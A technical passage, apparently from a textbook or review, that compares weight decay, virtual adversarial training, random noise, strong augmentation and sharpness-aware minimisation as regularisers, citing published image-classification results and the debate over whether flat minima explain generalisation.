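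This sensitivity comes partly from robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on new data peaks and then declines while the adversarial training loss keeps falling. Unlike catastrophic overfitting, it is gradual and also affects multi-step training. In *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani (2023) varied the weight decay coefficient in 7-step adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Small values led to robust overfitting, and large ones kept the network from fitting even its training data. The best fixed value, 0.00089, still allowed some overfitting.

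They replaced the fixed coefficient with one that changes at every step:

λ = c × ‖gradient of the loss with respect to the weights‖ / ‖weights‖,

where c is a constant to tune. The pull from weight decay then always has c times the strength of the pull from the loss. As the network fits its adversarial examples and the gradient shrinks, the decay weakens as well. The adversarial penalty in a linear model adjusts in a similar way, although its strength depends on the errors on individual examples and not on the gradient of a whole batch.

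The table compares the best fixed coefficient with the best adaptive setting on each dataset. Robust accuracy is under AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, at a max-norm radius of 8/255:

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, fixed | Clean accuracy, adaptive | Robust accuracy, fixed | Robust accuracy, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.3% | 87.1% | 45.2% | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.2% | 61.4% | 22.5% | 27.2% |
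| Tiny ImageNet | 47.9% | 48.5% | 16.7% | 19.7% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 92.0% | 93.0% | 44.2% | 47.1% |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 84.0% | 85.4% | 78.7% | 79.2% |
| Flowers | 91.0% | 90.4% | 32.4% | 39.2% |

Adaptive weight decay raised robust accuracy on all six datasets and clean accuracy on five. Ghiasi and colleagues tried up to twice as many settings for ordinary weight decay, so the comparison was fair to it. The networks trained with adaptive weight decay also had much smaller weights, with an L2 norm of 7.1 on CIFAR-10 compared with 35.6 for ordinary weight decay. An adversarially trained network can thus still overfit to its perturbed training examples, and penalising its weights reduces that overfitting but does little to replace the perturbations.

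## Does the worst direction regularise better than random noise?

Training on worst-case perturbations usually lowers test error more than training on random noise, even when the noise is much larger. In the main controlled comparisons, the advantage was under half a percentage point when every training image had a label, and up to five points when few did. Most of this evidence comes from virtual adversarial training (VAT), which finds the worst direction without using labels. Methods that apply heavy random distortions to images have since outperformed VAT, so the type of perturbation can matter more than finding the worst one.

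### Why random noise does so little

The worst perturbation of L2 length ε points along the weight vector w and changes a linear score by ε‖w‖₂. With many inputs, a random perturbation of the same length is almost always nearly perpendicular to w. Its root-mean-square effect on the score is ε‖w‖₂/√n for n inputs, which is 1/28 of the worst-case change for a 784-pixel MNIST image.

The effect on the loss is smaller still, because half of all random directions raise the correct-label score. The first-order changes in the loss cancel on average, leaving only the effect of its curvature. In the earlier logistic regression example, the worst perturbation lowered the score from 1.5 to 0.9 and added 0.140 to the loss. If the input had 784 entries, random perturbations of the same L2 length would typically change the score by about 0.02 and add about 0.00003 to the loss on average, roughly 4,000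 times less.

Max-norm noise has the same weakness. Moving every pixel up or down by ε at random typically changes the score by ε‖w‖₂, while the worst perturbation changes it by ε‖w‖₁. The ratio is again 28 for 784 weights of equal size, and smaller if a few weights are much larger than the rest.

Goodfellow and colleagues described adversarial training as a search for hard examples among noisy inputs. Training on every point within ε of an image would also make the model insensitive to small changes, but most of those points are no harder to classify than the original. The worst-case loss is an upper bound on the average loss under noise of the same maximum size, so lowering it limits the average loss too.

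### Adversarial training and noise on MNIST

Goodfellow and colleagues trained maxout networks on MNIST with their mix of clean and fast-gradient-sign examples. The networks also used dropout, which switches off random units during training. Adversarial training reduced the original network's test error from 0.94% to 0.84%, a difference of ten images out of 10,000.

They then enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer. Without adversarial training, the larger network overfitted slightly and had an error of 1.14%. With it, the error on clean validation images levelled off, but the error on perturbed validation images kept changing, so they used the perturbed images to decide when to stop training. Five runs on all 60,000 training images averaged 0.782% error, with four at 0.77% and one at 0.83%.

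The fall from 1.14% to 0.782% overstates the gain because, without adversarial training, the smaller network did better than the larger one. Compared with the best network trained without it, adversarial training avoided about 16 errors per 10,000 images. Goodfellow and colleagues also noted that their result was statistically indistinguishable from the 0.79% that another group had reached with pre-training and dropout. Adversarial training did let them use a larger network without overfitting, as one would expect of a regulariser.

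The effect on attacked images was much larger. The error under a fast-gradient-sign attack with ε = 0.25 fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Goodfellow and colleagues also trained control networks on two kinds of random noise of the same maximum size, which gave almost no protection. The error under attack was 86.2% after training with ε randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel, and 90.4% after training with each pixel's change drawn uniformly between −ε and ε.

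They reported only the noise-trained networks' error under attack, so these controls do not show which method gives better clean accuracy. VAT's developers later ran that comparison.

### How VAT finds the worst direction without a label

To measure how much a perturbation changes the model's own prediction, Miyato and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a prediction p at the original input and p′ at the perturbed one is

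D(r) = the sum over classes of p log(p/p′).

The divergence is zero when the two predictions agree and positive otherwise. If a prediction of 80% for one of two classes drops to 70%, the divergence is 0.026. If it drops only to 75%, the divergence is 0.007, a little over a quarter as much, because for small changes the divergence grows roughly with the square of the change.

VAT looks for the r of L2 length at most ε that makes D(r) largest. Its approximation has four steps:

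1. **The gradient is useless at the starting point.** D is zero at r = 0 and never negative, so r = 0 is a minimum and the first derivative there is zero. The linear approximation behind the fast gradient sign method therefore gives no direction.
2. **Use the curvature instead.** To second order, D(r) ≈ ½ rᵀHr, where H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of D with respect to the input at r = 0. Among vectors of length ε, this is largest when r lies along H's dominant eigenvector, the direction in which D curves most. Its value there is ½ε²λ₁, where λ₁ is H's largest eigenvalue.
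3. **Approximate the eigenvector by power iteration.** Computing the eigenvectors of H exactly takes time proportional to the cube of the number of inputs. Power iteration is the same power method that finds the Jacobian's largest stretch. Here it starts from a random direction d of length 1, then repeatedly multiplies it by H and rescales it.
4. **Avoid computing H.** The product Hd is approximately the gradient of D at r = ξd, divided by a tiny number ξ (Miyato and colleagues used 0.000001). The gradient at r = 0 would normally have to be subtracted first, but it is zero. One backpropagation to the input gives the gradient at ξd, and rescaling it to length ε gives the perturbation.

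As an example of power iteration, suppose H has eigenvalues of 10 and 1 along two axes and the random starting direction is (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying by H gives (6, 0.8), which is (0.99, 0.13) after rescaling. The curvature is 4.2 along the starting direction and 9.8 along the new one, close to the maximum of 10.

One iteration was enough in Miyato and colleagues' experiments. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, the test error was 14.18% with one iteration, 14.19% with two and 14.25% with four. They concluded that λ₁ must be much larger than the second eigenvalue in these networks, but warned that other datasets and models might need more iterations.

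The full objective is the ordinary loss on the labelled examples plus α times the average of D at the perturbed inputs, over both labelled and unlabelled examples. When updating the weights, VAT treats the perturbation and the clean prediction as constants. In *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015) found that the derivative of the perturbation with respect to the weights was too volatile to be useful and that ignoring it gave better generalisation. An update with K power iterations takes K + 2 sets of backpropagation, so VAT with one iteration takes about three times as much computation as ordinary training.

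VAT has two settings, the perturbation radius ε and the penalty weight α. For small perturbations, the penalty is proportional to αε², so changing one has much the same effect as changing the other. Miyato and colleagues fixed α at 1 and tuned only ε. On CIFAR-10, the best radius produced images that were close to unrecognisable, and larger radii made the model smooth its predictions over images that no longer looked natural.

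#### What VAT penalises in a linear classifier

For logistic regression, the second-order penalty with α = 1 is

½ p(1 − p) ε²‖w‖₂²,

where p is the predicted probability of either class. It is a squared L2 weight penalty whose strength varies from example to example. The strength is greatest when the prediction is 50% and fades as the prediction becomes confident, whether or not the prediction is right. In the earlier example with weights (2, −1) and a score of 1.5, an L2 radius of 0.2 gives a VAT penalty of about 0.015 for either label. Adversarial training with the same radius adds 0.098 if the model is right and 0.379 if it is wrong.

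VAT therefore relies on the loss on labelled examples to correct confident mistakes. Unlabelled examples near the decision boundary have the largest penalties, so training tends to move the boundary into gaps between clusters of inputs. Miyato and colleagues illustrated this with 8 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled points in two dimensions. Early in training, the network gave different labels to points in the same cluster. Later, the labelled points determined the prediction for their whole cluster. Moving the boundary into these gaps helps only if the clusters correspond to the classes.

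### The largest eigenvalue or the sum

Random noise of length ε penalises the average of the same quantity, ½ rᵀHr, over all directions. This average is ε²/(2n) times the sum of H's eigenvalues, where n is the number of input dimensions. VAT's penalty is ε²/2 times the largest eigenvalue alone.

At equal radius, noise is much weaker. For a softmax classifier,

H = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J,

where J is the Jacobian of the class scores, p is the vector of predicted probabilities and diag(p) is the matrix with those probabilities on its diagonal. The probabilities sum to 1, so with ten classes H has at most nine non-zero eigenvalues. On MNIST, the noise penalty is therefore at most 9/784, or about 1/87, of VAT's.

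Increasing the radius or α can make up for this difference in strength, but noise still penalises a different quantity. Suppose one network has eigenvalues of 10 and 1 at some input and another has 6 and 5. Noise penalises them equally, because both sums are 11. VAT penalises the first network more, which pushes training towards predictions that are about equally sensitive in every direction. Miyato and colleagues expect this to improve generalisation when the true label probabilities around an input vary equally smoothly in all directions. If the right answer changes quickly in some direction, VAT would smooth over that change.

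Random noise also makes the weight updates less consistent, because each update uses a different direction. On MNIST, the relative variation of the penalty's gradient was up to three times as large for noise as for VAT. To test whether this explained VAT's advantage, Miyato and colleagues averaged the gradients from nine random perturbations at every update and used the best α for noise, 7. This made the variation no larger than VAT's at the start of training. VAT with one perturbation and α = 1 still did better, so they attributed much of its advantage to choosing the worst direction.

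### Direct comparisons

The 2015 paper first compared the two on small artificial problems. Each had 16 training points on either two interlocking half-moons or two circles, in a plane embedded in 100 dimensions. The researchers trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 units, tuned each regulariser separately, and averaged the results over 50 random samples of the data.

Only adversarial training and VAT found the intended boundary in both problems, and their test errors were much lower than those of the other methods. Random noise succeeded only on the half-moons and dropout only on the circles, while L2 weight decay failed on both. The two curves occupy only two of the 100 dimensions, so most of a random perturbation lies in directions that carry no information about the class.

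In the 2017 paper, Miyato and colleagues compared VAT with random noise on image datasets, using the same network for both. The noise baseline was VAT without the power iteration. On MNIST, they searched radii from 0.05 to 5 for VAT and from 1 to 50 for noise, which allowed larger perturbations to make up for the weaker effect of noise. The table shows their test errors.

| Dataset | Labelled images | No perturbation | Random noise | VAT |
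|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1.11% | 0.84% | 0.64% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 6.67% | 6.30% | 5.81% |
| MNIST | 1,000 | – | 1.58% | 1.27% |
| MNIST | 100 | – | 6.81% | 1.36% |
| SVHN | 1,000 | – | 8.41% | 6.83% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | – | 18.56% | 14.87% |

In the last four rows, both methods also used the remaining training images without their labels.

#### With all the labels

VAT had the lowest error in both fully labelled tests, but random noise also reduced error. Noise achieved more than half of VAT's improvement over the unperturbed network on MNIST, and somewhat less than half on CIFAR-10. The MNIST errors are averages over ten runs, with standard deviations of 0.03 to 0.06 points, so the gap between noise and VAT on MNIST is probably real, though it is only about 20 test images.

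Miyato and colleagues also ran adversarial training on MNIST and got errors of 0.79% under a max-norm limit and 0.71% under an L2 limit. The max-norm version, which Goodfellow and colleagues used, was only slightly better than well-tuned noise. VAT misclassified seven fewer images per 10,000 than the L2 version.

On CIFAR-10, changing the architecture helped more than changing the perturbation. A 1,001-layer ResNet and a 190-layer DenseNet reached published error rates of 4.62% and 3.46%, compared with 5.81% for VAT on a smaller convolutional network. Miyato and colleagues chose an ordinary network so that they could attribute any improvement to the regulariser.

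#### With few labels

VAT's advantage over noise was largest on MNIST with 100 labels, where noise had five times VAT's error. The error with noise also varied more between runs, with a standard deviation of 1.30 points compared with 0.03 for VAT. With 1,000 labels, the difference of 0.31 points was smaller than the noise method's standard deviation of 0.54, so that comparison does not show which method is better.

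The unlabelled images matter as much as the direction of the perturbation. In the 2015 paper, a plain network trained only on the labelled images had an error of 21.98% with 100 labels and 4.32% with 3,000. VAT, which also used the unlabelled images, had errors of 2.33% and 1.25%. That paper used different networks, so these figures are not directly comparable with those in the table.

Miyato and colleagues tuned the MNIST radius on 1,000 labelled validation images, ten times as many as in the smallest labelled training set. Someone with only 100 labels in total could not tune it as well.

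On a larger network without data augmentation, adding entropy minimisation, a penalty on unsure predictions, to VAT reduced the CIFAR-10 error from 14.18% to 13.15% and the SVHN error from 5.77% to 4.28%. With small random shifts and, on CIFAR-10, horizontal flips, the errors fell to 10.55% and 3.86%. Random transformations and worst-case perturbations therefore had partly different effects.

### Independent tests and stronger baselines

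A method's developers may tune it more carefully than they tune its rivals. In *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018) reimplemented VAT and several competitors on the same 28-layer Wide ResNet. They gave each method, and a baseline trained without unlabelled data, 1,000 tuning trials.

| Method | CIFAR-10 error, 4,000 labels | SVHN error, 1,000 labels |
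|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 20.26% | 12.83% |
| Pseudo-labelling | 17.78% | 7.62% |
| Π-model | 16.37% | 7.19% |
| Mean Teacher | 15.87% | 5.65% |
| VAT | 13.86% | 5.63% |
| VAT with entropy minimisation | 13.13% | 5.35% |

Pseudo-labelling trains the network on its own confident predictions. The Π-model compares the network's predictions for the same image under two random alterations, and Mean Teacher compares the network with a running average of its earlier weights. VAT did best on CIFAR-10 and tied with Mean Teacher on SVHN, which supports the idea that a worst-case direction regularises better than random alterations. VAT's SVHN error changed little as the number of labels fell, while the Π-model's rose.

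Some alternatives that used no unlabelled data came close to VAT or beat it. A larger, heavily regularised network reached 13.4% error on CIFAR-10 with only the 4,000 labelled images. The standard network reached 12.09% when pre-trained on a small-scale version of ImageNet and then fine-tuned on the same 4,000 images. After Oliver and colleagues removed the 252 ImageNet classes that resembled CIFAR-10's, its error was 12.91%. Transfer to SVHN gave no convincing results, so pre-training depends on having a related labelled dataset.

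They also tested unlabelled images from classes that the network was not learning. All the semi-supervised methods performed worse with these images, sometimes worse than with no unlabelled data. They did not retune the methods for this test, so better settings might reduce the harm. Such images are a practical risk for VAT because its penalty pushes the network towards a consistent answer around every unlabelled image, including those that belong to none of the classes.

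### Strong augmentation

VAT's perturbations stay within a ball of radius ε around each image. Suzuki and Sato (2020), in *Adversarial Transformations for Semi-Supervised Learning*, point out that this doesn't link two images of the same class that are more than 2ε apart. For example, a photograph of a dog and a slightly rotated copy have the same label but can be far apart in pixel space. Raising ε doesn't solve the problem, because the ball can then extend into another class.

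Their method searches for the worst transformation as well as the worst noise. It uses VAT's second-order approximation and power iteration, but applies them to the parameters of an affine transformation (a combination of shifting, rotating, scaling and shearing) together with added noise. They also raised ε gradually from zero during training, so that the smoothing covered the inside of the allowed region as well as its edge. They used Oliver and colleagues' test settings and combined VAT with entropy minimisation:

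| Method | CIFAR-10 error, 4,000 labels | SVHN error, 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| VAT | 13.68% | 5.32% |
| VAT, gradually raised radius | 13.26% | 5.17% |
| Random transformation and noise | 12.71% | 6.06% |
| Worst-case transformation and noise | 11.70% | 3.10% |
| Worst-case transformation and noise, gradually raised radius | 11.26% | 2.86% |

The third and fourth rows compare random and worst-case changes of the same kinds and sizes. Worst-case changes did better on both datasets, although on CIFAR-10 the one-point gap is only slightly larger than the random version's standard deviation of 0.82. Worst-case search therefore still helps when the allowed changes include realistic ones. The first and third rows show that random transformations beat VAT's worst-case noise on CIFAR-10 but not on SVHN. Using transformations requires knowing which ones preserve the label. Letting the search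 shift individual pixels freely raised the CIFAR-10 error above VAT's, probably because it could break up the shapes of objects.

Later work mostly kept the richer transformations and dropped the search. Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, use two altered versions of every unlabelled image:

1. Flip or shift the image slightly and compute the network's prediction.
2. If the most likely class has a probability of at least 0.95, treat that class as the label. Otherwise ignore the image for now.
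3. Distort the original image heavily with randomly chosen transformations and blank out a patch of it.
4. Train the network to give the label from step 2 to the distorted image.

FixMatch had an error of 4.26% on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, and 5.07% with only 250. VAT had an error of 13.86% with 4,000 labels in Oliver and colleagues' tests, but this gap exaggerates the difference between the methods. The later training set-up alone lowered Mean Teacher's error from 15.87% in Oliver and colleagues' implementation to 9.19% in Sohn and colleagues', and VAT might have improved as much. Even so, FixMatch's error was less than half of Mean Teacher's in Sohn and colleagues' implementation.

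FixMatch differs from VAT in more than its perturbations, since it also discards low-confidence predictions and turns confident ones into hard labels. Its success is therefore not a clean test of random against worst-case perturbations, but it does show that random ones can regularise very well when they are large and mostly preserve the label. The argument about high dimensions applies to unstructured noise, which spreads evenly over all directions, most of which hardly affect the output. Cropping, rotating or recolouring a photograph moves it in directions in which natural images vary.

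#### Semi-supervised methods for text

*USB* (2022), a benchmark of semi-supervised methods, reports that VAT did slightly worse on text classification than training on the labelled texts alone. VAT's average error over ten settings was 33.50%, compared with 32.91% for labelled texts alone, 33.09% for Mean Teacher and 29.86% for FixMatch. VAT might have been expected to compare better on text, which has no equally obvious set of heavy distortions.

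VAT beat labelled-only training in six of the ten settings in that average and matched it in a seventh. Most of VAT's average deficit came from film reviews with only 20 labels, where its error was 32.59%, compared with 20.63% for labelled-only training. With so few labels, the model's early predictions are often wrong, and VAT encourages the model to repeat them on nearby inputs.

### Where VAT is still in use

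VAT is largely absent from recent comparisons on standard image benchmarks. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MTSSL*, compare their method with 14 earlier ones, not including VAT. Their best method uses FixMatch's weak-and-strong augmentation scheme and reaches 95.17% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 40 labels and 95.21% with 250. VAT's results from 2017 and 2018 are therefore useful evidence about perturbation directions, but a poor guide to the accuracy now achievable with few labels.

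VAT is still used in specialised applications with few labels and many unlabelled images. Sweeney, Krone-Martins and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Learning for Lensed Quasar Detection*, used it to look for quasars that appear as several images because a foreground galaxy bends their light. Astronomers know of only about 650, but the team had millions of unlabelled images. They compared a VAT-trained convolutional network with a two-stage model, in which an autoencoder (a network that learns to compress images) supplied the inputs for a separate classifier.

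The two-stage model did much better on labelled test data, with an F1 score of 0.897 compared with 0.58 for VAT. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true objects found. On unlabelled images, the team judged informally that both models produced similarly good candidates. The two-stage model wrongly favoured crowded fields of stars, which were missing from its labelled examples. VAT did not, and Sweeney and colleagues think this is because its classifier had learned from such fields in the unlabelled data. However, VAT mistook interacting galaxies for lensed quasars. An earlier version of the two-stage model found the one new lensed quasar that the project confirmed.

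## What changes when the weights are perturbed instead of the inputs?

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) trains a model to keep its loss low when its weights move a short distance in the direction that raises the loss most. In most published comparisons it lowers error on ordinary test images, by between a few hundredths of a percentage point and about five points, but each update takes twice the usual computation. Counterexamples and experiments since 2023 show that the standard explanation for this improvement is incomplete. According to that explanation, SAM finds flat regions of the loss, where small changes to the weights raise the loss only slightly, and flat models generalise better. Flat weights also give only limited protection against attacks on the input.

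### From a bound on test loss to an algorithm

Nobody attacks the weights of a typical image classifier, so SAM needs a different motivation from adversarial training. Foret and colleagues found one in a bound on the expected loss on new data. Write θ for the weights, v for a change to them, L for the training loss and ρ for the radius. With high probability over the choice of training set,

expected loss on new data ≤ [ max over ‖v‖₂ ≤ ρ of L(θ + v) ] + h(‖θ‖₂²/ρ²),

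where h is an increasing function. With n training examples and k weights, h is roughly √(k log(1 + ‖θ‖₂²/ρ²)/n). The bound requires that adding Gaussian noise to the weights does not reduce the expected loss on average. Foret and colleagues expect this to hold at the end of training, though not for every θ.

The bound serves mainly as motivation. For realistic networks it is far too large to predict an error rate. With 50,000 examples, 10 million weights and ρ = 0.05, the right-hand side exceeds 1 once the norm of the weight vector passes about 0.007, and real weight vectors have much larger norms. The proof also bounds the average loss under random weight noise, then replaces that average with the larger worst-case loss, so it gives no reason to prefer worst-case perturbations to random ones. That preference has to rest on experiments.

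The exact form of h depends on details of the proof, so Foret and colleagues replaced it with an ordinary squared L2 penalty. SAM's objective is

min over θ of [ max over ‖v‖₂ ≤ ρ of L(θ + v) ] + λ‖θ‖₂².

Weight decay therefore stays in the objective as a separate term. In the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 experiments, Foret and colleagues used a weight decay coefficient of 0.0005 or 0.001, which they had tuned before adding SAM.

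#### The two steps

Let g now be the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. One SAM update has four parts:

1. Compute g on a batch of examples.
2. Move the weights uphill to θ + ρg/‖g‖₂, the worst point within the radius if the loss were linear.
3. Compute the gradient on the same batch at that point.
4. Go back to θ and take an ordinary downhill step with the gradient from step 3, plus weight decay.

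Suppose a model has two weights, (1, 0.1), and the loss is ½(θ₁² + 10θ₂²), which curves ten times as strongly along the second weight. The gradient is (1, 1). With ρ = 0.1, the uphill step leads to (1.07, 0.17), where the gradient is (1.07, 1.71). SAM's update is therefore 71% larger than a plain gradient step along the sharply curved direction, but only 7% larger along the flatter one.

The gradient at the shifted point is approximately g + ρHg/‖g‖₂, where H is the Hessian of the loss with respect to the weights. This expression is exactly the gradient of L + ρ‖g‖₂. For a small radius, SAM is therefore a gradient penalty like the one implied by adversarial training, but with the gradient taken with respect to the weights instead of the input.

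Step 4 ignores how the uphill direction changes as θ changes, which the exact derivative of the objective would include. Adversarial training takes the same shortcut when it treats the perturbation as a constant. For a small radius, the omitted term is of order ρ²/‖g‖₂, so it matters little until the gradient becomes small. Foret and colleagues saw this pattern in a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10, where the updates with and without the term pointed in almost the same direction for the first half of training and diverged as the model approached convergence. The version without the term had the lower test error, and they could not explain why.

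#### One perturbation for many examples

In adversarial training each input gets its own perturbation, whereas in SAM a group of examples shares one. Foret and colleagues call the group size m. They split each batch across several processors, each of which computed its own perturbation, so m was smaller than the batch. Smaller values of m tended to give better test accuracy. Sharpness of the loss over small groups also predicted the gap between training and test performance better than sharpness over the full training set, although their generalisation bound uses the full set.

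A more thorough search for the worst perturbation helped very little. With one uphill step, a WideResNet's test error was 2.77% on CIFAR-10 and 16.72% on CIFAR-100. With five steps, the errors were 2.77% and 16.60%, even though the five-step search found a much larger rise in the loss.

### Effect on test error

SAM needs two gradient computations per update, so Foret and colleagues let the baseline, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), train for twice as many epochs. They then reported the better of its results at the normal and doubled lengths. They chose ρ on a tenth of the training set that they had held out, and averaged five runs of every experiment. The table shows some of their test errors:

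| Network and data augmentation | CIFAR-10, SGD | CIFAR-10, SAM | CIFAR-100, SGD | CIFAR-100, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, 200 epochs, flips and crops | 3.5% | 2.7% | 18.8% | 16.5% |
| WideResNet-28-10, 1,800 epochs, AutoAugment | 2.2% | 1.6% | 16.1% | 12.8% |
| PyramidNet, flips and crops | 4.0% | 2.7% | 19.7% | 14.6% |
| PyramidNet with ShakeDrop, AutoAugment | 1.6% | 1.4% | 10.6% | 10.3% |

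AutoAugment is a learned set of image distortions, and ShakeDrop is a regulariser that randomly disturbs the network's layers. SAM helped least where these methods already provided most of the regularisation. The results did not depend on careful tuning of the radius ρ. With ρ fixed at 0.05, SAM still matched or beat SGD in every CIFAR experiment.

On ImageNet, SAM lowered the best error of a ResNet-152 from 20.3% to 18.4%. When training went from 200 to 400 epochs, the error of a ResNet-101 rose from 20.9% to 22.3% with SGD but fell from 19.4% to 19.0% with SAM. The advantage is smaller for short training runs. A ResNet-50 had an error of 22.5% after 100 epochs of SAM and 22.3% after 200 epochs of SGD, which takes the same amount of computation.

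#### Fine-tuning and wrong labels

Foret and colleagues also fine-tuned two large pre-trained networks, EfficientNet-b7 and EfficientNet-L2, on nine image datasets. SAM had the lower error in all 18 comparisons. The smaller network's error fell from 1.16% to 0.63% on flower photographs and from 8.15% to 6.80% on aircraft. The larger network had less room to improve, and its error on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.34% to 0.30%.

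Weight perturbation gave its largest gains when some training labels were wrong. Foret and colleagues randomly changed a share of the CIFAR-10 training labels, trained a ResNet-32, and tested it on correctly labelled images. The table compares their test accuracies with the published results of MentorMix, a method designed for noisy labels. Mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels.

| Share of labels changed | SGD | Mixup | SAM | MentorMix |
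|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 84.8% | 93.0% | 95.1% | 95.6% |
| 40% | 68.8% | 90.0% | 93.4% | 94.2% |
| 60% | 48.2% | 83.8% | 90.5% | 91.3% |
| 80% | 26.2% | 70.2% | 77.9% | 81.0% |

The error depended heavily on the radius ρ. Foret and colleagues tuned ρ for a variant that first trains with SAM, then retrains from scratch on the first model's predictions. With 60% of the labels changed, this variant's validation error was 8.7% at ρ = 0.1, but 47.1% at 0.05 and 23.3% at 0.2. They chose ρ using correctly labelled validation images, which someone with a badly labelled dataset may not have.

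### Does flatness explain the gains?

SAM finds flatter weights. Foret and colleagues measured the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the curvature in the most sharply curved direction, and found about 24 after normal training and 1.0 after SAM. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber had already proposed in the 1990s that flat minima generalise better. The intuition is that the loss surface on test data is slightly shifted from the one on training data, which does little harm if the surface is flat.

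#### Sharpness depends on how one writes the function

A model that computes abx from one input x, with the loss ½(ab − 1)² for the example x = 1, y = 1, fits perfectly whenever ab = 1. The Hessian at such a point has one non-zero eigenvalue, a² + b², which measures the sharpness. The weights a = b = 1 have a sharpness of 2, while a = 10 and b = 0.1 have a sharpness of about 100, although both compute the same function. In this model, sharpness at a perfect fit is the same quantity that weight decay penalises.

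Adaptive sharpness removes this ambiguity by scaling the perturbation of each weight by the weight's size. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) tested whether adaptive sharpness predicts test error. One test used 56 vision transformers with the same architecture, which another group had trained from scratch on ImageNet with different amounts of weight decay, data augmentation and dropout. The researchers measured how often ranking the models by sharpness agreed with ranking them by test error. The correlation was close to zero or negative. On shifted versions of the test set it was often negative, meaning sharper models tended to have lower error.

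They also fine-tuned CLIP, an image-and-text model, on ImageNet, and the language model BERT on a text task. Across all their experiments, sharpness correlated more strongly with training settings such as the learning rate than with generalisation. Higher learning rates went with lower test error on some tasks and higher test error on others.

Earlier studies had found stronger correlations between sharpness and generalisation, mostly on CIFAR-10 and SVHN with convolutional networks that had no skip connections. Foret and colleagues cite one that compared 40 complexity measures and found that a measure based on sharpness correlated best with generalisation. Andriushchenko and colleagues' result therefore suggests that the earlier correlation does not carry over to modern architectures and larger datasets.

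#### Do the flattest models always generalise?

Even if sharpness correlates only weakly with generalisation, every very flat model might still generalise well, while sharp models might do so for other reasons. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, note that sharp models with good test accuracy seem to be the main reason the correlation is weak, and test instead whether all very flat models generalise.

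Their inputs were lists of d numbers, each +1 or −1, and the label was the product of the first two. Their networks had one hidden layer of ReLU units. They measured sharpness as the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, because earlier theory shows that SAM with one example per batch reduces this quantity. Small changes to the architecture gave three different outcomes:

| Hidden layer | Do all the flattest perfect fits generalise? | Did SAM generalise? |
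|---|---|---|
| No constant terms | Yes | Yes |
| Constant terms | No | No |
| Constant terms and simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

Wen and colleagues proved that, among models without constant terms, all the flattest ones generalise once the number of training examples is a little more than proportional to d. But plain gradient descent with weight decay also reached perfect test accuracy in their experiment, and sharpness fell during training although the objective had no sharpness term.

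Constant terms make it possible to memorise. Let u be a training input, a list of d values that are each +1 or −1. A hidden unit that computes max(0, u·x − (d − 1)) outputs 1 for u and 0 for every other such list. A network with one such unit per example fits the training set and outputs zero everywhere else. Wen and colleagues proved that a memorising network of this kind can have the lowest sharpness of any perfect fit. With 100 examples and d = 30, it would be right on only those 100 of about a billion possible inputs. Another network with equally low sharpness generalises perfectly, so sharpness does not distinguish the two.

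The third row is the hardest to reconcile with the flatness explanation. Some of the flattest models there also fail to generalise, yet SAM found one that does, so something other than low sharpness must have guided it. These results come from tiny networks on an artificial task and don't show how often flat memorising solutions occur in practice, but they show that flatness alone does not guarantee generalisation.

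### Does the direction of the perturbation matter?

Han, Kleesiek and Kamp (2026), in *Probing SAM Perturbations Through Statistical Replay*, tried to isolate the part of SAM that improves accuracy. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 250 epochs with several kinds of weight perturbation. In one control, they kept the rest of SAM but replaced the uphill perturbation with a random one of the same length.

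In another test, which they call replay, they recorded SAM's perturbations and computed the mean and standard deviation for each weight over every ten batches. They then drew new perturbations from these statistics while training a separate network with SGD. Pure replay used only the recorded statistics, and mixed replay added equal random noise to all weights. A last group of runs used the random noise alone. The table gives averages over the final 50 epochs and three runs, and for replay and noise it shows the setting with the highest validation accuracy among those that they ran three times:

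| Training | Weight decay | Training accuracy | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | 0.0002 | 100.0% | 80.47% |
| SAM with a random direction of equal length | 0.0002 | 99.0% | 76.48% |
| SGD | 0.0002 | 99.0% | 76.69% |
| SGD | none | 100.0% | 78.08% |
| Pure replay | none | 100.0% | 78.64% |
| Mixed replay | none | 96.9% | 80.12% |
| Random noise alone | none | 95.7% | 80.11% |
| Random noise alone | 0.0002 | 88.3% | 81.62% |

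A random step as long as SAM's did no better than SGD, so the direction of the step is essential at that radius. Foret and colleagues had also found that random perturbations of a fixed length did worse than worst-case ones. Short random steps across millions of weights have little effect for the same reason that small random noise on inputs has little effect.

Much larger random noise closes the gap. In the best run without weight decay, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.075 per weight. Across the roughly 11 million weights of a ResNet-18, that gives a perturbation with a norm of about 250, compared with SAM's radius of 0.09. With weight decay, random noise beat SAM by more than a point. The noise seems to work differently, though, because SAM fitted the training set almost perfectly, while the networks trained with noise got up to 12% of it wrong.

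Han and colleagues also penalised curvature directly, using the Hessian of the network's last layer. The best of three penalties reached 78.6%, closer to SGD's result than to SAM's. This is further evidence against a simple curvature explanation, though the experiment covered only one layer and a few penalty strengths.

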